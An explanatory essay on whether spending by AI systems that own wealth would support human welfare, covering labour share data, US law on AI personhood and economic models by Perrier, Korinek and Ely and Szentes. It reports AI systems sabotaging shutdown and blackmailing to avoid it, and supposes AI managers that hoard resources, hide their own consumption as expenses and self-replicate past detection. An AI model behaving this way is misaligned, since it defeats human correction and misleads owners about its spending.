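# Wealth Owned by AI Systems: Whether Its Spending Would Support Human Welfare and Political Power

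## How spending reaches people, and what changes when the owner is an AI

AI-held wealth would be property, such as shares, machines or land, whose returns an AI system could spend on its own ends, with no person entitled to the money. It is still hypothetical. AI systems that trade shares or place orders today use AI-managed wealth, which belongs to people and organisations. Who counts as an owner is partly a legal matter. Household spending now supports other people's jobs and wages and brings governments tax revenue. If AI systems came to own a large part of the world's capital and received the returns, would their spending do the same?

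An ordinary household that receives a dollar of profit spends most of it, perhaps on groceries. The grocer uses that money to pay the cashier, the wholesaler, the trucker, the farmer, the landlord and the tax office, and the shop's owners keep whatever remains. A billionaire will probably consume less of the dollar, since the rich have tended to save more than the poor, as Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation. If the billionaire buys newly issued shares with the savings, the company that issued them may build a factory with the money and pay builders and toolmakers. If the billionaire buys old shares, the money goes to the seller, and where it goes next depends on what the seller does with it.

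Now let the dollar go to an AI system, which has no need of groceries. It might buy electricity, chips or computing time, or pay for more copies of itself. This money too becomes somebody's income, and some of it would reach human workers at the power company and the chip factory. But groceries benefit people twice over, because the cashier earns a wage and the household eats. Computing time that an AI system buys for its own purposes gives people the wage at most. (An AI system might also want to spend money on people. Nothing rules that out, but nothing in the working of markets guarantees it either.)

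### The circular flow and the labour share

Economists call this movement of money the circular flow of income. Firms pay out wages, rent, interest and profit. The recipients spend the money or hand it to someone who will, and the spending returns to firms as sales. Statisticians can therefore measure an economy at two points. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures spending on goods and services, while gross domestic income, as Bloomberg (2026) explains, measures the income earned and costs incurred in producing them. The two measures should match, and they nearly do. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the official US release, reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent and real gross domestic income at 4.4 per cent.

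GDP includes only final spending on consumption, investment and government services. It leaves out inputs that firms use up in making something else. The flour a bakery buys does not count separately, because the price of the bread already covers it. Investment here means spending on new buildings, equipment and software. Buying existing shares does not count, because it only changes who owns them. Statisticians then add exports and subtract imports, since spending on imports pays producers abroad.

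Household consumption is by far the largest part of US GDP. It made up 67.9 per cent in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*, and 68.2 per cent in September 2025, according to YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures*, which draws on the same agency's data. The Bureau's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* gives an annual rate of $22.3 trillion for the third quarter of 2026. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence to AI gradually, without a sudden takeover, uses a round figure of 70 per cent, which is close enough for now.

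Consumption's share of US GDP has varied widely. It was about 60 per cent through the 1960s and 48.4 per cent in 1944, when the war effort took up much of what the country made. The highest figure in the series is 81.8 per cent, for 1932, when Americans were doing badly. Investment had collapsed in the Depression, which left consumption as most of GDP. A high or falling consumption share therefore doesn't show by itself whether people are prospering.

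Investment can also drive growth more than consumption does. Of the 4.3 percentage points of growth in the third quarter of 2026, investment contributed 3.74, consumption 2.78 and government 0.97, while net exports subtracted 3.21, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate* (2026). In *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter*, Brown (2026) credited AI investment and consumer spending for the quarter's growth, which was first estimated at 3.4%. People own the companies making these investments, so this is not an example of AI ownership, but it does show that buying machines for AI can raise total spending nationally.

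The most important income figure here is the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60 per cent of US GDP and call it remarkably stable for over a century, but official figures are now well below that. Employees' pay and benefits fell from 53.0 per cent of gross domestic income in 2021 to 50.9 per cent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported a further fall to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since 1929. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' figure for 1929 is 49.5 per cent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives 52.7 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since that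 series began in 1947.

These numbers differ partly because they measure different things. The share of gross domestic income covers only employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes the self-employed, assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector, but it covers only nonfarm business, about 76 per cent of GDP. The 60 per cent comes from another dataset. Differences in definition don't explain a record low in a series of nearly eighty years, which counts against the claim of long stability. AI is not the obvious cause of the decline, either. GDN Online, reporting the previous record low in August 2026, described a decline of several decades and named weaker unions and globalisation among the causes.

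The labour share determines how much of national income depends on who owns capital. Let λ be the labour share and θ the fraction of all capital that AI systems own. If all non-labour income is a return on capital, and AI-held capital earns the average return, AI owners receive θ(1 − λ) of national income before tax and people receive the rest. With a labour share of 60 per cent and half of all capital owned by AI systems, AI owners get 20 per cent of income. If the labour share falls to 10 per cent and ownership stays the same, they get 45 per cent.

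Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically moved between 20 and 40 per cent. According to Trammell, one reason it has not kept rising is that capital and labour depend on each other. A third hammer adds little when there are only two hands to swing it, so as capital accumulates, its return falls and wages rise. Robots and computers that could do everything human workers do would stay useful however many there were, so capital's share would approach 100 per cent and labour's would approach zero. This argument depends on full automation. If some important goods still required human labour, Trammell expects that demand for that labour would soar, and labour's share could even rise.

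### Co-movement and feedback

To say that AI owners' spending would "track" human welfare can mean two different things, and it helps to have a test for each.

- **Co-movement:** when AI owners spend more, can people obtain more than they otherwise would?
- **Feedback:** when people do badly, do AI owners lose by it?

An owner can pass either test and fail the other. A retired couple who live in a village on dividends from abroad show co-movement without feedback. The village gains when they spend more at the bakery, but their dividends don't fall when the village has a bad year. A factory owner who employs the whole village but lives and shops in a distant city shows feedback without co-movement, since an epidemic in the village would ruin the owner, whose spending all goes elsewhere. Feedback protects people more durably than co-movement, which lasts only as long as the owner happens to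 want what people sell. With feedback, even an indifferent owner has a selfish reason to want people healthy, skilled and able to pay.

In an economy of households, spending roughly passes both tests because the workers, the customers and many of the owners are the same people. Kulveit and colleagues use the example of coffee. A consumer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup because farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas, mostly out of self-interest, keep up a long chain of production. Consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work too. When households buy more coffee, drinkers get the coffee they want and baristas get more work. When households lose their incomes, coffee companies lose sales and their shareholders lose dividends. If farmers and baristas fall ill, there is less coffee to sell. Nobody has to intend any of this, but Kulveit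 and colleagues worry that it has worked only because production has always needed people.

That claim is only roughly true, because markets respond to purchasing power, and a hungry person without money adds nothing to the demand for bread. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, by Trammell's figures, and 42 per cent held no stocks in 2022. These people depend on wages, public support or the help of others. They spend so little that the owners of large companies will hardly notice if that spending stops, so the poor already have little effect on the rich through what they buy.

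Output and workers' pay also move together only loosely. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in US nonfarm business rose by 2.4 per cent and real hourly pay by only 0.7 per cent, while nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the year to the second quarter, output per hour rose by 2.5 per cent and real hourly pay fell by 0.1 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues concede that real markets fall short, citing monopolies and side effects on third parties among other failings, and they note that human demand sustains human trafficking. A fair comparison would set AI owners against this economy rather than an ideal one.

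An owner's spending can reach people through four channels. The most direct is wages and jobs, which depend on how much human work goes into the things the owner buys. The second is prices and products, since a large buyer can make some goods cheaper by paying for better ways to produce them and others more expensive by outbidding people for them. The third is taxes, which governments may collect on the owner's income, purchases or assets and spend on citizens. The fourth is political leverage, because a state that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to listen to them. The same spending can help people through one channel and hurt them through another. For example, an AI owner that buys a lot of electricity might create well-paid jobs for electricians and raise everyone else's power bill.

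### Relative and absolute loss

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, of which people get 90 and AI owners get 10. If output grows to 1,000 units and people get 270, they suffer a relative loss, because their share falls from 90 per cent to 27 even though they have three times as much as before. If they get only 60 of the 1,000 units, their share falls to 6 per cent and they also suffer an absolute loss, because they have a third less than they started with.

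People receive their share of the economy multiplied by its size, so their share can fall a long way without making anyone poorer if the economy grows enough to compensate. If the share falls from 90 per cent to 27 per cent, the economy must grow by a factor of at least 3.3 for people to keep what they had. Even then, the total doesn't show how it is divided, and people as a group can have three times as much while those who lived on wages have nothing.

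Kulveit and colleagues make the same distinction between relative and absolute disempowerment, but they regard relative disempowerment as a grave loss even if nobody's quality of life falls, because humanity could no longer direct economic resources to ends of its own choosing. Whether that is right depends on what one thinks wealth is for. The 270 units could look like a good bargain to someone who cares only about what people can consume, but not to someone who cares about who decides what the economy makes.

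A relative loss can also become an absolute one, and rising money incomes may hide it. Suppose people earn $90 and spend $45 of it on housing and energy. Their income doubles to $180, but AI owners have grown richer much faster, and their bidding for the same land and power raises the price of housing and energy sixfold. The same housing and energy now cost $270, which is 50% more than people's entire income. Cheap entertainment and free software would compensate for some of this loss, but they can't replace housing or energy.

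## Ownership by an AI, management by an AI and ownership by people

Suppose an AI system runs a company that makes a profit of $1 million a year. Where the money goes depends on who has a right to it and who actually decides how to spend it. If the AI system has a right to the money and also decides how to spend it, the company is AI-held wealth. If the AI system only decides how to spend the money, as a fund manager does for pensioners, the company is AI-managed wealth.

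Paper ownership falls between AI-managed and AI-owned wealth. People own the shares, but none of them directs what the company spends, and none could easily start. Ordinary shareholders, such as people with pensions in index funds, don't direct spending either, but the managers who do are people, and shareholders can sue them or vote them out. Under paper ownership, no person makes the decisions at any level. Legally, the company looks just like AI-managed wealth, but its purchases could be the same as if the AI system owned everything.

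### Hard cases

At Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). People set up the shop in April 2026 as an experiment, and they can presumably close it and keep whatever it has earned. That makes it AI-managed wealth owned by people, however many of the decisions Luna makes.

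Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the coins without a bank's approval. If an AI agent has the only copy of the key, the person who put the money in may still legally own the coins but have no way to get them back. That person could end the spending by no longer paying for the agent's server, but this wouldn't return the money. The website Claw Times described an agent called Manfred that could trade more than 30 cryptocurrencies, and reported that Manfred's limited liability company (LLC) belonged to the agent. That claim sounds like the promoters' description. A court would probably treat the person who formed the company and funded the wallet as the owner.

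If two LLCs were each the sole owner (legally, the "member") of the other, and an AI system ran both, profit could circulate between them indefinitely without any person having a claim to it. If courts accepted this arrangement, the AI would effectively hold the wealth, even though the companies would legally own it.

It is unsettled whether an AI agent can legally start or run a company without a person in charge. John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that some states do not clearly prohibit a company run this way (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). His co-author Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, was more cautious about her own state. Government Technology reported that she told a state commission an AI agent probably could not start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the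 rules. The two statements are compatible because starting, operating and owning a company are separate legal acts.

A charitable foundation has no owners, even when people run it. It has a purpose, such as paying for malaria nets, and trustees who must spend the money on that purpose. If an AI system replaced the trustees, the wealth would be AI-managed rather than AI-owned as long as somebody, usually a state attorney general, could enforce the purpose. Vaguer purposes are harder to enforce. An AI system running a foundation "for the advancement of knowledge" could buy computing time for nearly anything and defend the purchase as research.

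### What US law allows

No US state treats an AI system as a person who can own things, and at least four have ruled it out by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies to recognise AI systems, bodies of water, land or plants as legal persons. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, has challenged the law in court.

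More bills are pending. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and The Regulatory Review listed others in Ohio, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri. In September, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a law to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot be used to avoid criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Legislators seem more worried about liability than about AI owning wealth. The Oklahoma bill's sponsor, for example, wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

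Ohio's bill would prohibit AI systems from owning property and from holding leadership positions in a business, according to the official summary, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). Missouri's bill would also keep AI out of property ownership and corporate roles, Fox News reported. A statute like Tennessee's, which only defines "person", blocks AI from owning wealth but appears not to restrict AI management. Ohio's restriction on management would also make it harder for a person to own a business on paper while an AI runs it.

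Delaware, by contrast, may let AI agents manage companies. A draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose manager is an AI agent. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, so its company law matters far beyond the state. The draft sets a 30-month trial under a supervising committee and excludes banking. Quinn reported that nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November 2026. James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, has asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

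An AIC could hold property and take on debts at its agent's direction. But it must have exactly one member, either a human being or a Delaware company, and that member has the right to the profits. The agent or the member may decide to pay profits out if enough capital stays in the company. The member can also close the company and collect whatever remains after its debts, and an AIC that loses its member has to wind up. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper against AI personhood, objects that such a company would give its agent the rights of a corporation in practice. The objection holds for day-to-day powers such as signing contracts but not for ownership, because the agent can never keep the money against the member's wishes.

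The draft would still permit paper ownership. The member has to keep the company adequately funded and owes it duties of loyalty and care, but never has to take any money out. The clause that bars one AIC from being the member of another covers only direct ownership. It doesn't mention an ordinary LLC placed between the two, so it would be up to the committee to notice a loop like the one described above.

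A state could have a practical reason to let AI systems hold assets. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey for economists, describes two ways to assign liability when an AI agent breaks a contract or causes harm. The state could require every agent to have a registered human or company that is liable for everything the agent does, but the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Or the state could make the agent a legal person with assets in its own name, which a court could seize to pay damages. That would provide money for victims, but it would not settle who gets the money that no victim claims.

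An AI system can be a legal person, as a company is, and still belong entirely to people, who could easily be the ultimate owners of its wealth. Claudio Zucca's abstract, in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability, which protects owners from the debts of what they own. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business into many of them, each with too little capital to pay for the harm it does.

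### Perrier's delegates and their divergence

Economists usually divide the world into people, who have preferences and welfare, and tools, which have neither. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, sorts AI systems into four categories instead. A *tool* does what its technology and its assigned task determine, and it has no welfare. A *delegate* chooses on behalf of somebody else, its principal, and only the principal's welfare counts. An *agent* counts as having welfare because it acts in the economy as an independent decision-maker. A *welfare subject* counts because of what it is, for example because it can suffer, whether or not it decides anything. (Perrier's "agent" is narrower than the everyday term for software that carries out tasks. Luna would be a delegate.)

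Perrier then measures how far a delegate departs from what is good for its principal:

D(d) = U_d − W_π(d)

Here d is the delegate, U_d is the objective it pursues, and W_π(d) is the welfare of its principal, π(d). The subtraction is meaningful only if U_d and W_π(d) are measured on a common scale.

Suppose an AI assistant can spend a person's budget on basket A or basket B. Basket A is worth 10 to the person and scores 11 on the assistant's objective, a divergence of 1. Basket B is worth 6 and scores 12, a divergence of 6. The assistant buys B, which leaves the person 4 points worse off than A would have. The loss arises because the divergence differs between the baskets. If the assistant scored every basket exactly 5 points higher than the person does, it would still pick the one the person would have picked. The loss can be no greater than the divergence at the basket bought minus the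 divergence at the basket that is best for the person, which here is 6 − 1 = 5.

Delegates can also hire other delegates, and their errors then add up along the chain. If a person values basket B at 6, the assistant scores it 8 and a shopping service hired by the assistant scores it 12, the assistant adds 2 to the total error of 6 and the service adds 4. Errors in opposite directions would cancel, but this is less likely if every firm in the chain designs its agent to favour the firm's own products.

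Managed wealth fits this scheme well, and paper ownership roughly corresponds to a delegate that diverges greatly from a principal who cannot correct it. AI-held wealth fits badly because every delegate in the model acts for a principal whose welfare counts, and every "agent" has welfare that counts in its own right. Perrier stresses that a system need not have welfare merely because it acts autonomously, but the model has no category for an AI system that owns capital, answers to nobody and feels nothing. It could include such a system only indirectly, for instance as an external effect on everyone else. Yet this owner's spending is the most worrying for people, since nobody would benefit from what it bought for itself.

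### What AI shoppers do to purchases and prices

An AI system that pursues the wrong objective harms the person it acts for. When AI systems shop for millions of people, their errors can affect everyone else too. Hadfield and Koh describe two distortions that arise because people can't fully specify what they want. The simpler one is that the system buys a poor bundle of goods for its user, as if the user had made a mistake. The other is that prices stop reflecting what people want, so producers respond to the software's errors.

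Hadfield and Koh give two conditions that together rule out this second distortion. The market must be so large that no single buyer moves the price, and the mistakes must be independent and average zero. Suppose a million assistants buy apples, each for a different household. If half of them, at random, buy one apple too many and the other half buy one too few, total demand and the price are still right, although every household has the wrong number of apples. If every assistant buys one too many, growers see demand for a million apples that nobody wants, and they plant trees to meet it.

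The second condition is the doubtful one. Assistants that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that copies of one agent could make correlated errors across many firms. A marketplace might also pay to have the assistants favour it. But the errors need not hurt buyers. In a model by Dai and Koh, which the survey cites, a gap between what people want and what their software chooses can lower prices enough to leave consumers better off.

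An earlier version of the survey includes a darker model, by Ely and Szentes, in which machines can produce either consumer goods or more machines. Some "mutant" machines multiply too fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from good ones. Hadfield and Koh report that the mutants take over in every stable outcome, until machines produce only machines and human consumption falls to zero. The machines are a factor of production, so this can happen without anyone granting them property. The result is extreme, and people would presumably try to stop such a collapse by some means other than prices.

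### If the AI's own welfare counts

So far, an AI owner's spending on itself has counted as a benefit to people only through the wages and other income it pays them. If the owner has welfare, the spending also benefits the owner. Perrier's model makes the consequence precise using Pareto efficiency. An outcome is Pareto efficient if nobody who counts could be better off without somebody else who counts being worse off. Suppose an AI owner uses 10 units of electricity to run computations for its own purposes. If the AI doesn't count, giving those units to people is a Pareto improvement, because they are better off and nobody who counts is worse off. If the AI does count, the transfer makes it worse off, so efficiency alone no longer justifies the transfer.

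The model takes as an input which AI systems count, so its mathematics can't settle that question. The Regulatory Review cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems will have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. Hoel and Aguirre think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood. People's wages, jobs and tax revenue would be the same whether or not AI systems were conscious. A conscious AI owner that bought nothing from people would leave them just as poor as an unconscious one would, although an outside observer might regret the outcome less. Whether AI systems should have property rights is a separate question that depends on more than welfare.

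### Whether AI systems would accumulate wealth

This would matter little in practice if AI systems never came to own much. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that by default they wouldn't. He accepts that people may lose their wages, but argues that some will still own capital, which very capable AI systems can invest for them. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income comes from capital and goes to its human owners.

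If AI systems do earn wages, Davidson expects competition to drive those wages down to subsistence, meaning the cost of running the system. Say that an hour of an AI worker's time costs $2 in computing and earns $5. Anyone can make $3 by running another copy. Copies multiply until the wage has fallen to $2, or until the demand for chips has pushed the running cost up to the wage. In both cases the AI worker has no disposable income, which is what remains of its income after the cost of running itself. If chips are scarce, the gain goes to whoever owns the chips. (Davidson adds that governments could tax AI wages if they stayed high.)

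The argument is about people as a group, and Davidson says it implies that wealth would be heavily concentrated among the few who own capital. It also assumes that AI systems don't sabotage their owners.

Critics in the discussion that followed doubted that subsistence wages for AIs would protect anyone. Human beings could have multiplied until they too lived at subsistence, and this would hardly have saved the monkeys whose forests they cleared, because a large population with no savings still uses land and energy. The reply is that no part of the human economy exists to supply monkeys, whereas people would own the AI economy and could direct it to supply them. This is a good reply if people do own the AI economy and can direct it, since chips would then take up resources only because people gained from it. But the whole case then depends on ownership, and the level of AI wages matters less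 than it first seemed.

Critics correctly added that some firms grow rich despite competition, so zero disposable income is a limit that real AI systems might approach without reaching. A firm can stay profitable when it has something rivals can't copy, such as a network of users or the benefits of size. Identical copies of one model have no such advantage over each other, but a system with private data or a long record of honest dealing might. Even then, the system grows rich only if it is allowed to keep the profit. Otherwise the profit belongs to the people who own the system, as a company's profit belongs to its shareholders.

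If AI systems could keep what they earned, a small initial share of capital might grow into a large one. Suppose they owned 1 per cent of all capital, every owner earned 8 per cent a year, AI owners reinvested everything and people spent half of their returns. The wealth of AI owners would grow by 8 per cent a year and that of people by 4 per cent, so AI systems would own half of all capital after about 122 years. If capital returned 40 per cent a year, this would take about 30 years. It could happen even if AI systems' wages only covered their running costs, because the first 1 per cent could come from gifts or bequests. Davidson describes a possible future in which people come to think it fine for AI systems to pursue their own preferences with a growing part of the economy.

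Another reply is that property rights depend on the state. A share certificate pays its owner only while courts and police enforce it, and a government that no longer needs its citizens' work might stop enforcing it. Davidson grants that states would have less reason to serve ordinary citizens, but he thinks the people with formal power would keep it. The reply shows that human owners are less secure than he assumes, but not that AI systems would get the wealth, since officials could take it for themselves. AI owners would also need the state's protection, which they currently lack in law. The wallet with a secret key is a partial exception, because whoever holds the key can control the funds largely without a court's help.

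The most serious reply is that people can remain the legal owners of wealth without controlling it or benefiting from it. For example, someone might own a company worth $10 million whose AI manager reinvests all the profit in computing and advises against paying a dividend every year. The owner agrees each time, having no way to check the advice. The books might not even show a profit, because an AI manager that decides how much computing it needs can record its own consumption as a business expense. Its disposable income would then be zero on paper, however much it spent on itself. All this could happen without AI wages or any change in property law. Davidson lists something close to it as one of two ways people could lose economic influence, with AI systems spending on people's behalf and failing to represent their interests. He attributes the danger to misaligned AI, meaning systems whose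 goals differ from what people intended.

He also doubts that competition would push towards AI systems owning capital. He points out that a person can compete just as well by letting AI systems earn as much as possible with no oversight. That seems right, and it is a good reason to expect people to keep legal ownership. But an owner who exercises no oversight will not notice when the company stops acting in their interest. Competition would also reward the owners who check least, at least until they try to withdraw money.

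## What AI owners would spend their returns on

Suppose the law let an AI system keep the returns on its capital, and these came to $1 million a year. It would first have to pay for electricity, storage and new chips to replace worn-out ones. If that cost $200,000, its disposable income would be $800,000. (An AI system that lived on wages alone might have none, if competition pushed its wages down to its running costs.)

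Running costs can easily take more than a fifth. In March 2026 an AI agent called sami received $600 and instructions to live on it. According to sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026), a diary in the agent's name, the software activated it every five minutes to check for tasks, and at first this took 85 per cent of its budget. After a week the agent had earned nothing and had $499 left, so the 85 per cent must refer to a daily budget or to the money spent so far.

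The AI system could spend the other $800,000 on more computing time, either to think longer about each problem or to run copies of itself. Running copies is consumption if the AI system wants them for their own sake and investment if they earn money, but the electricity bill is the same in both cases. The AI system could also invest in an unrelated business, such as a bakery. The bakery would still sell its bread to people, so reinvestment need not stop an economy from serving people as long as they can pay.

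An AI owner might also spend on security. It could pay lawyers to defend its property, engineers to keep out hackers, and data centres in several countries to store backups. This spending might employ many people. If AI owners are guarding against each other, though, it has no natural limit, because two rivals that both double their spending on protection are no safer than before, and each has a reason to double it again.

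An AI owner might also give money to people or spend it on tastes of its own. It would pay musicians if it liked live concerts, but would buy little except chips and electricity if it liked very large prime numbers.

AI owners' tastes may matter less than they first seem to. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, repeats an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent system will seek to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources without limit, because these help with nearly any final goal. If so, an AI system that loves concerts and one that loves prime numbers would both start by buying chips and protection. The argument predicts later spending less well, since the system that loves concerts must eventually spend some of its savings on musicians.

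Current AI systems show these drives unevenly. Hadfield and Koh cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. Euronews (2026) reported on simulated societies that each ran on a single model. The agents running on ChatGPT-5 Mini neglected the actions they needed to survive and all died within seven days, while those running on Claude all survived.

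### Korinek's model of people and machines

Instead of dividing the world into people and tools, the economist Anton Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes people and machines in the same terms. Each takes up resources to maintain itself, to improve itself or to multiply. Korinek calls all of this absorption, so nobody has to decide whether a copy is consumption or investment. Each also supplies labour. The number of people or machines next year depends on how much they absorb this year. If they absorb exactly their subsistence level, their number stays the same, and if they absorb more, they multiply. Finally, people and machines together absorb everything that the economy makes:

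X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h and X_m are what people and machines absorb, Y is output, L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, A_h and A_m are their productivity, and T is a fixed factor such as land. A machine therefore absorbs output that people could have had, but it also adds to output by working.

Which effect wins depends on how productive machines are. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, shows this with an absorption frontier, which consists of all the combinations of people and machines that an economy can sustain permanently. In the simplest version of the model, human and machine labour are interchangeable:

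Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

Suppose that α is one half, that the land would support 100 people if there were no machines, and that a person and a machine each need one unit of output a year. If a machine does as much work as a person, the two compete one for one, and 30 machines leave room for only 70 people. If a machine does four times as much work as a person, the frontier bends outwards:

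| Machines | People |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 |
| 67 | 133 |
| 200 | 100 |
| 300 | 54 |
| 400 | 0 |

The first 67 machines benefit people because each adds more to output than its upkeep uses. After that, the land is so crowded that each additional machine adds less than its upkeep, and the difference comes out of people's share of output. With 200 machines, people have no more than they had with none.

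A machine can be more productive than a person and still not benefit people, because limited land reduces what each additional worker adds. Suppose 100 people work the land and produce an average of one unit each, but an additional worker would add only half a unit. A machine that absorbs one unit must then do the work of two people just to replace what it absorbs. In general, machines benefit people only if (1 − α)A_m/s_m is greater than A_h/s_h, where s_m and s_h are the subsistence levels of a machine and a person.

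Since each person absorbs one unit of output, the table's second column also gives the amount of output that people get. That reading doesn't depend on how many children they have. The table would make a poor population forecast, because people in rich countries don't multiply until they reach subsistence.

An economy's position on the frontier depends on who owns the land. At the point with 67 machines and 133 people, people collect all the rent and the machines get only their upkeep. Korinek notes that one could describe these machines either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". As machines acquire land, the economy moves down the table. Machines might start with some property, save more patiently than people do, or obtain resources by cunning or force.

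Korinek finds that if machines keep getting more productive, the amount of human labour the economy sustains shrinks towards zero, with three exceptions. The first is if machines have no property rights, so that the economy stays at the point that is best for people. The second is if machines don't need the land and other fixed factors that go into people's goods. The third is if machines need something that only human labour can make. AI-held wealth rules out the first exception by definition. The second looks doubtful because farms and data centres both need land and energy. The third is a form of feedback, since machines would lose something if people did badly.

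Korinek also applied the idea to the US accounts for the second quarter of 2018. Household consumption, counted as human absorption, was 68 per cent of GDP. Investment, counted as machine absorption, was 18 per cent, and government spending, counted as shared, was 17 per cent. The shares total more than 100 per cent because the country imported more than it exported. Investment is only a rough measure of machine absorption, since it includes new houses. Korinek thinks the machine figure is still far too low, because firms record most of what their AI systems absorb as inputs, which GDP leaves out. GDP could leave out an AI owner's electricity bill for the same reason.

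### Machines that favour their own copies

In Korinek's model, people are safe as long as they own everything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how mutant machines could take over even then. In its model, consumers own the firms and the electricity, and each firm decides how much electricity to give its machine, but not what the machine makes. Machines wear out after one period, so a machine that works as intended makes one copy to replace itself and puts everything else into consumer goods. A mutant, which can arise from a small coding error, makes more than one copy.

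If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine contains, the price of mutant machines falls to zero. Firms no longer gain from making them and give them less electricity, so they die out. If buyers can't tell machines apart at all, the mutants get as much electricity as any other machine and outnumber the rest.

Ely and Szentes focus mainly on the cases in between, where buyers see a noisy measure of how many copies the seller's machine made. They prove that even a very accurate measure isn't enough.

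Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with errors following a triangular distribution, so that large errors are rarer than small ones. Well-behaved machines then score between 0.9 and 1.1. A mutant that makes 1.01 copies scores above 1.1 only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers scrap all its copies whenever that happens, its line grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, in each generation. After 1,000 generations the line is about 140 times its original size, as long as the mutants remain rare enough not to change prices. A mutant that made 1.02 copies would do worse, because buyers would catch it 2 per cent of the time, which would cancel its advantage.

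The dangerous mutants are therefore the ones that barely differ from a well-behaved machine. A more accurate measure reduces how far these mutants can differ, but never eliminates them. In the only stable outcome, people still own all the electricity, but its price is zero and machines make nothing that people could buy.

The result depends on buyers being unable to tell mutants apart perfectly. It also depends on Ely and Szentes's assumption that errors become vanishingly rare towards the edge of their range. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers who scrapped everything suspicious would catch the 1.01-copy mutant 5 per cent of the time, and it would die out.

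Buyers also don't need to understand how a machine works, as long as they can tell whether it differs from one they trust. This is easy for exact copies of software, because comparing checksums (short numbers computed from the whole file) will almost certainly reveal even a single altered character. Checking is much harder when AI systems train their successors, since a successor is supposed to be different. The model is therefore more worrying when applied to AI systems that design new ones than to AI systems that copy themselves.

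*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper, disputes the idea that natural selection will favour selfish AI. It argues that people do the selecting and can choose docile, obedient systems, as breeders do with animals, and that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish ones. It concedes that AI systems that reproduced without human supervision would be a grave danger. An AI that owns wealth comes close to this case, because it could pay for another copy of itself without first satisfying a human buyer. It also wouldn't have to hide the copying, because nobody would be entitled to the consumer goods it could have made instead.

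### The arithmetic of saving

Differences in growth rates can quickly change how total spending is divided between people and AI owners. Suppose people account for 70 of every 100 units of spending and AI owners for 30. Human spending grows by 3 per cent a year and AI spending, including investment, by 20 per cent. AI owners overtake people during the sixth year. After ten years, people spend 94 units and AI owners 186, so the human share has fallen to about 34 per cent even though human spending has risen by 34 per cent. After twenty years, the human share is about 10 per cent.

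If AI owners earned 25 per cent a year on their capital, a very high return, and reinvested four fifths of it, AI spending would grow at 20 per cent a year. If they earned 8 per cent and reinvested everything, the human share after ten years would still be 59 per cent.

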